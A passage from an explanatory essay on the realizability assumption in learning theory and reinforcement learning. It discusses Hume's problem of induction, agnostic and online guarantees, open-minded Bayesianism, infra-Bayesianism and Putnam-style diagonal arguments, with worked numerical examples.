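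Sterkenburg and Grünwald think one step in Hume's argument is mistaken. Hume held that all inductions rely on a single principle, that nature is uniform. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whom they cite, objects that although every induction needs some assumption, it does not follow that they all need the same one. In the corridor example, a modeller has to defend the claim that each step discounts the reward by 0.9, not the claim that nature is uniform. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds the need to justify specific assumptions like this less troubling than the need to justify a single enormous assumption that nobody can test. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think this settles the matter, but they agree that it is closer to how people question assumptions in practice.

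A guarantee that holds only under an unknown condition can still be useful. Suppose a modeller is 90% confident that her class contains the truth, and that a learner's error rate is then at most 1%. In the worst case its error rate is 100% if she is wrong, so her expected error rate is at most

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 10.9%.

More data can remove at most 0.9 percentage points of this total, while raising her confidence to 99% would bring it down to about 2%. Based on the guarantee, she should therefore spend her effort learning more about the problem instead of collecting more examples of the same kind. She cannot use the guarantee to check whether her initial 90% was reasonable.

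Some Bayesians think that figure needs no outside support. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that if a prior states what a person really believes, Bayesian updating gives the best predictions according to those beliefs. Most practitioners choose a prior partly for convenience, so they need a separate reason to believe that one of its hypotheses is correct. Even a sincere belief can be false, and the learner's predictions can then stay wrong forever, as with the coin flips in runs of doubling length.

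### Choosing the method that can succeed

Another reply is that some methods are still better than others, even though any generalization may turn out to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which fits both the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that those examined before some future date are green and the rest are blue.

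The same puzzle arises in the corridor if it has no end and contains either no locked door or exactly one at an unknown distance. The learner starts at the exit and tests one new cell at a time. One method assumes that there is no door until the learner finds one. Whether or not there is a door, this method eventually gives the right answer and keeps it. Another method always predicts a door just beyond the last cell tested, so it never gives the right answer if there is no door.

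This argument does not require doors to be unlikely, but it depends on the list of possibilities. The encyclopedia notes that with other lists the same reasoning favors predicting a change of color. The argument also guarantees only eventual success, and gives the learner no way to know when it has succeeded. An offline learner whose data stop at cell 2 cannot test further cells, so the argument gives it no reason to prefer either answer about a door at cell 10.

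### Facts about the domain

In practice, people defend a function class by citing what they know about the problem. According to John Norton's material theory of induction, all inductions are supported this way, by particular facts rather than a universal rule. One measurement of a pure metal's melting point supports a claim about all samples of that metal, because chemists know that the samples share the same structure. Measuring one candle's melting point doesn't support a similar claim about all candles, because manufacturers use different waxes. The two inferences have the same form, so their form cannot explain why only the first is good.

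On this view, the function class c × 0.9^k is justified if the modeller built the corridor and knows that it contains no doors, but not if she only noticed that the curve fits three returns.

The main objection is that the supporting facts need support too. The modeller's knowledge of the corridor relies on the doors having stayed as she left them, and the chemists' knowledge came from earlier experiments. Norton argues that his theory escapes Hume's problem because it denies that there are universal rules of induction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt this and cite the philosopher Thomas Kelly's objection that the demand for justification never ends. They also accept general rules of induction if local assumptions are among the inputs, whereas Norton rejects every formal scheme, including the Bayesian one.

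Experts usually know how an environment works, but not how much total reward follows from each state. An engineer may know the equations of a pendulum without knowing the shape of its optimal value function, and in Dong and colleagues' environment, simple rules lead to very complicated policies. Domain knowledge therefore often supports a class of models better than a class of value functions, though this helps only if one of the models is right.

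### Promising less

Agnostic guarantees only compare the learner with the best member of the class, and do not assume that the class contains the truth. A modeller who wants a good result must still believe that some member is good. This belief is weaker than realizability, and in classification she can check it by measuring the learned classifier's error on new data.

One version of this approach does not require independent examples. The learner combines the predictions of several forecasters according to their past success. With 1,000 forecasters and 10,000 rounds, a standard method of this kind has an expected error rate at most 1.9 percentage points above that of the best forecaster, whatever the sequence of outcomes. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has argued that such results solve Hume's problem, because they show it is reasonable to follow methods that have succeeded.

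Wolpert disagrees. Averaged over all sequences, this learner is wrong half the time, like any other. The guarantee limits how far the learner can fall behind any one forecaster, but does not make it better on average. According to Wolpert, conventional Bayesian decision theory gives no reason to prefer a method because it has such a limit. The forecasters may also all be poor. If each is wrong 45% of the time, the guarantee allows an error rate of 46.9%.

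When rewards depend on many steps, the agnostic approach can also require exponentially many runs, as Li's results show.

### Revising the class

A modeller can start with a small class and replace it when the data refute it. With noise-free labels, this requires few extra examples if she decides in advance which classes to try and in what order. She can divide the permitted chance of error δ among them, giving the kth class δ/(k(k + 1)), so that the shares add up to at most δ however many classes there are. If she ends up using the tenth class, the bound on the number of examples is ln(110)/ε higher than if she had considered only that class, or 470 higher at ε = 0.01.

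In practice, revisions usually come from ideas that nobody had when data collection began. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed an "open-minded" Bayesianism to allow for this. In some versions, the learner reserves part of its prior for a catch-all hypothesis, which stands for all hypotheses not yet formulated. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the learner gives it part of the reserve. In another version, the learner has no reserve and assigns the new hypothesis a probability when someone proposes it.

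An ordinary Bayesian learner whose prior includes the truth will eventually make the right predictions. A chapter of de Heide's *Bayesian learning* (2021) shows that open-minded learners can lose this guarantee, even after someone has proposed the true hypothesis. If false hypotheses keep arriving, each can take a share of the probability and distort the predictions. The guarantee holds if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving.

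Suppose a coin is fair and the learner already considers that hypothesis. After every flip, someone adds the hypothesis that the next flip is certain to be heads. If the learner gives each new hypothesis a probability of 60%, it always predicts heads with a probability of at least 60%.

Small priors are not enough to prevent this, because people can propose hypotheses after seeing the data and make them fit perfectly. For example, a new hypothesis might assign probability 1 to the 20 flips already observed. A fair coin produces that exact sequence with probability 2^(−20), about one in a million. If the learner gives the new hypothesis a prior of one in a million and then applies Bayes' rule to the old flips, the hypothesis ends up with a probability of 51%.

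In the remedy de Heide presents, the learner treats a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the old data exactly as well as the learner itself did. In the example, the new hypothesis stays at a probability of one in a million until new flips arrive. Together with the limited reserve, this restores a form of the guarantee. But a true hypothesis also gets no credit for explaining the old data. Even if it predicts every flip with certainty, it needs about 20 new flips to become as probable as the fair coin.

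The restored guarantee applies only once someone has proposed the true hypothesis, and the theory does not explain how to come up with new hypotheses or when to look for them. Adding a wrong candidate to a class of value functions can also break Bellman completeness.

### Assuming a property of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed mainly by Vanessa Kosoy, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability for everything the learner might observe. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa (2020) instead use a set of probability distributions to state one property of the world and leave the rest open. Their example is the hypothesis that every other bit in a sequence is 0, which can be true however complicated the rule for the remaining bits is.

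Suppose the agent can bet a dollar at even odds on the next bit in each round, or pass. It evaluates each policy by its worst expected result over all the distributions in the set. For this hypothesis, the best policy is to bet on 0 in every second round and pass in the others. This policy earns 50 cents per round on average, whatever the other bits are.

The agent does not know which property holds, so it has to learn this from a class of such hypotheses. According to *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), a successful learner's average reward will be at least about as high as the best worst-case value guaranteed by any hypothesis in the class that is true of the environment. A hypothesis that allows everything is always true but guarantees nothing in the betting game. If the class also contains a true hypothesis about every other bit, the agent still gets its 50 cents.

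The strongest objection is that this approach needs its own version of realizability. The hypothesis class must contain a set of environments that includes the true one and is small enough to guarantee something useful. No finite sample can confirm that every other bit will always be 0. This weaker assumption is easier to satisfy, but the theory does not guarantee that the agent will exploit a pattern that no hypothesis in the class implies, such as 99% of the remaining bits being 0.

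Another limit is unrelated to realizability. The 2023 post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* points out that neither theory has a good account of traps, which are actions with irrevocable consequences. An agent with only one lock cannot learn by trial and error which button jams it permanently. The guarantees therefore cover only learnable classes, roughly those in which no brief mistake does too much damage.

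### Whether every class must leave out the world

The main motivation for infra-Bayesianism is the claim that realizability never holds for an agent in the real world. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy says that the world is far more complex than any model could capture, so no hypothesis in a learner's class describes it. Diffractor and Vanessa argue that a learner can only use hypotheses it has the resources to compute. The world contains the learner and may contain other agents that are even more complex, so describing it exactly would take more computation than the learner can perform.

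A construction that Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace to Hilary Putnam makes part of this precise. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence from the earlier ones, an environment can run the same program and then produce whichever bit the program gave the lower probability. The environment needs only slightly more computing power than the program, and a second program could predict it perfectly.

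Suppose the learner is Bayesian and its prior gives this environment positive probability. By the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, the learner would eventually assign probability close to 1 to each next bit. But the environment always outputs a bit to which the learner assigns probability at most 1/2, so the prior must give this environment probability zero. The same construction works for every computable Bayesian learner, so no such learner can have a prior that gives positive probability to every computable environment.

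This shows that every such class leaves out some environment, but the actual one may still be in the class, even though the world contains the learner. A short program can print its own text, and simple laws can produce complicated behavior, so an exact description of the world might be short. Computing predictions from a description of everything would very plausibly take too long, but a learner may not need to describe everything.

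### Value functions that are simpler than the world

A value function leaves out most of what happens in the world. Suppose every cell of the corridor has a screen showing a weather simulation too demanding for the learner to run. No model the learner can compute predicts its next observation exactly, so any class of such models is misspecified. But the screens do not affect the reward, so the value of cell k is still 0.9^k, and a class with one free parameter contains the true value function.

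The claim that non-realizability is unavoidable does not carry over directly to value functions, because many different worlds have the same Q*. Assuming that F contains Q* is therefore closer to assuming that the world has some property than to describing the world exactly. In that respect, it resembles assuming that the world has one of the easily computed properties that Diffractor and Vanessa want a learner to exploit.

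Putnam's construction has a counterpart for values. Suppose a learner chooses between two actions at every step. The environment runs a copy of the learner's deterministic program to find which action it ranks higher, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for the other. The state includes the whole history, so another agent could work out the right action each time. With γ = 0.9, the best possible return is always 10, so V* is constant. But Q* assigns 10 to the rewarded action and 9 to the other, so it depends on the learner's rankings. The learner always takes the action it ranks higher and gets no reward. If it is guaranteed to eventually act almost optimally whenever F contains Q*, then F cannot contain this Q*.

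Whether a real problem resembles the corridor with screens or this environment depends on what determines its rewards. A heating controller's rewards depend on temperatures, and nothing in the heating system predicts the controller's actions. A trading program's rewards depend on other programs that may be trying to predict its actions, so its action values can depend on computations as demanding as its own.

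Even for the heating controller, a class with a limited number of parameters will rarely contain Q* exactly, because simple formulas only approximate how walls and weather behave. The modeller then needs a reason to believe that the misspecification error will stay small even after her algorithm multiplies it. Amortila and colleagues found a factor of 2/(1 − γ) for one setting. With γ = 0.99, that factor is 200, so an error of 0.001 in the best member of the class can become an error of 0.2 in the learned values.
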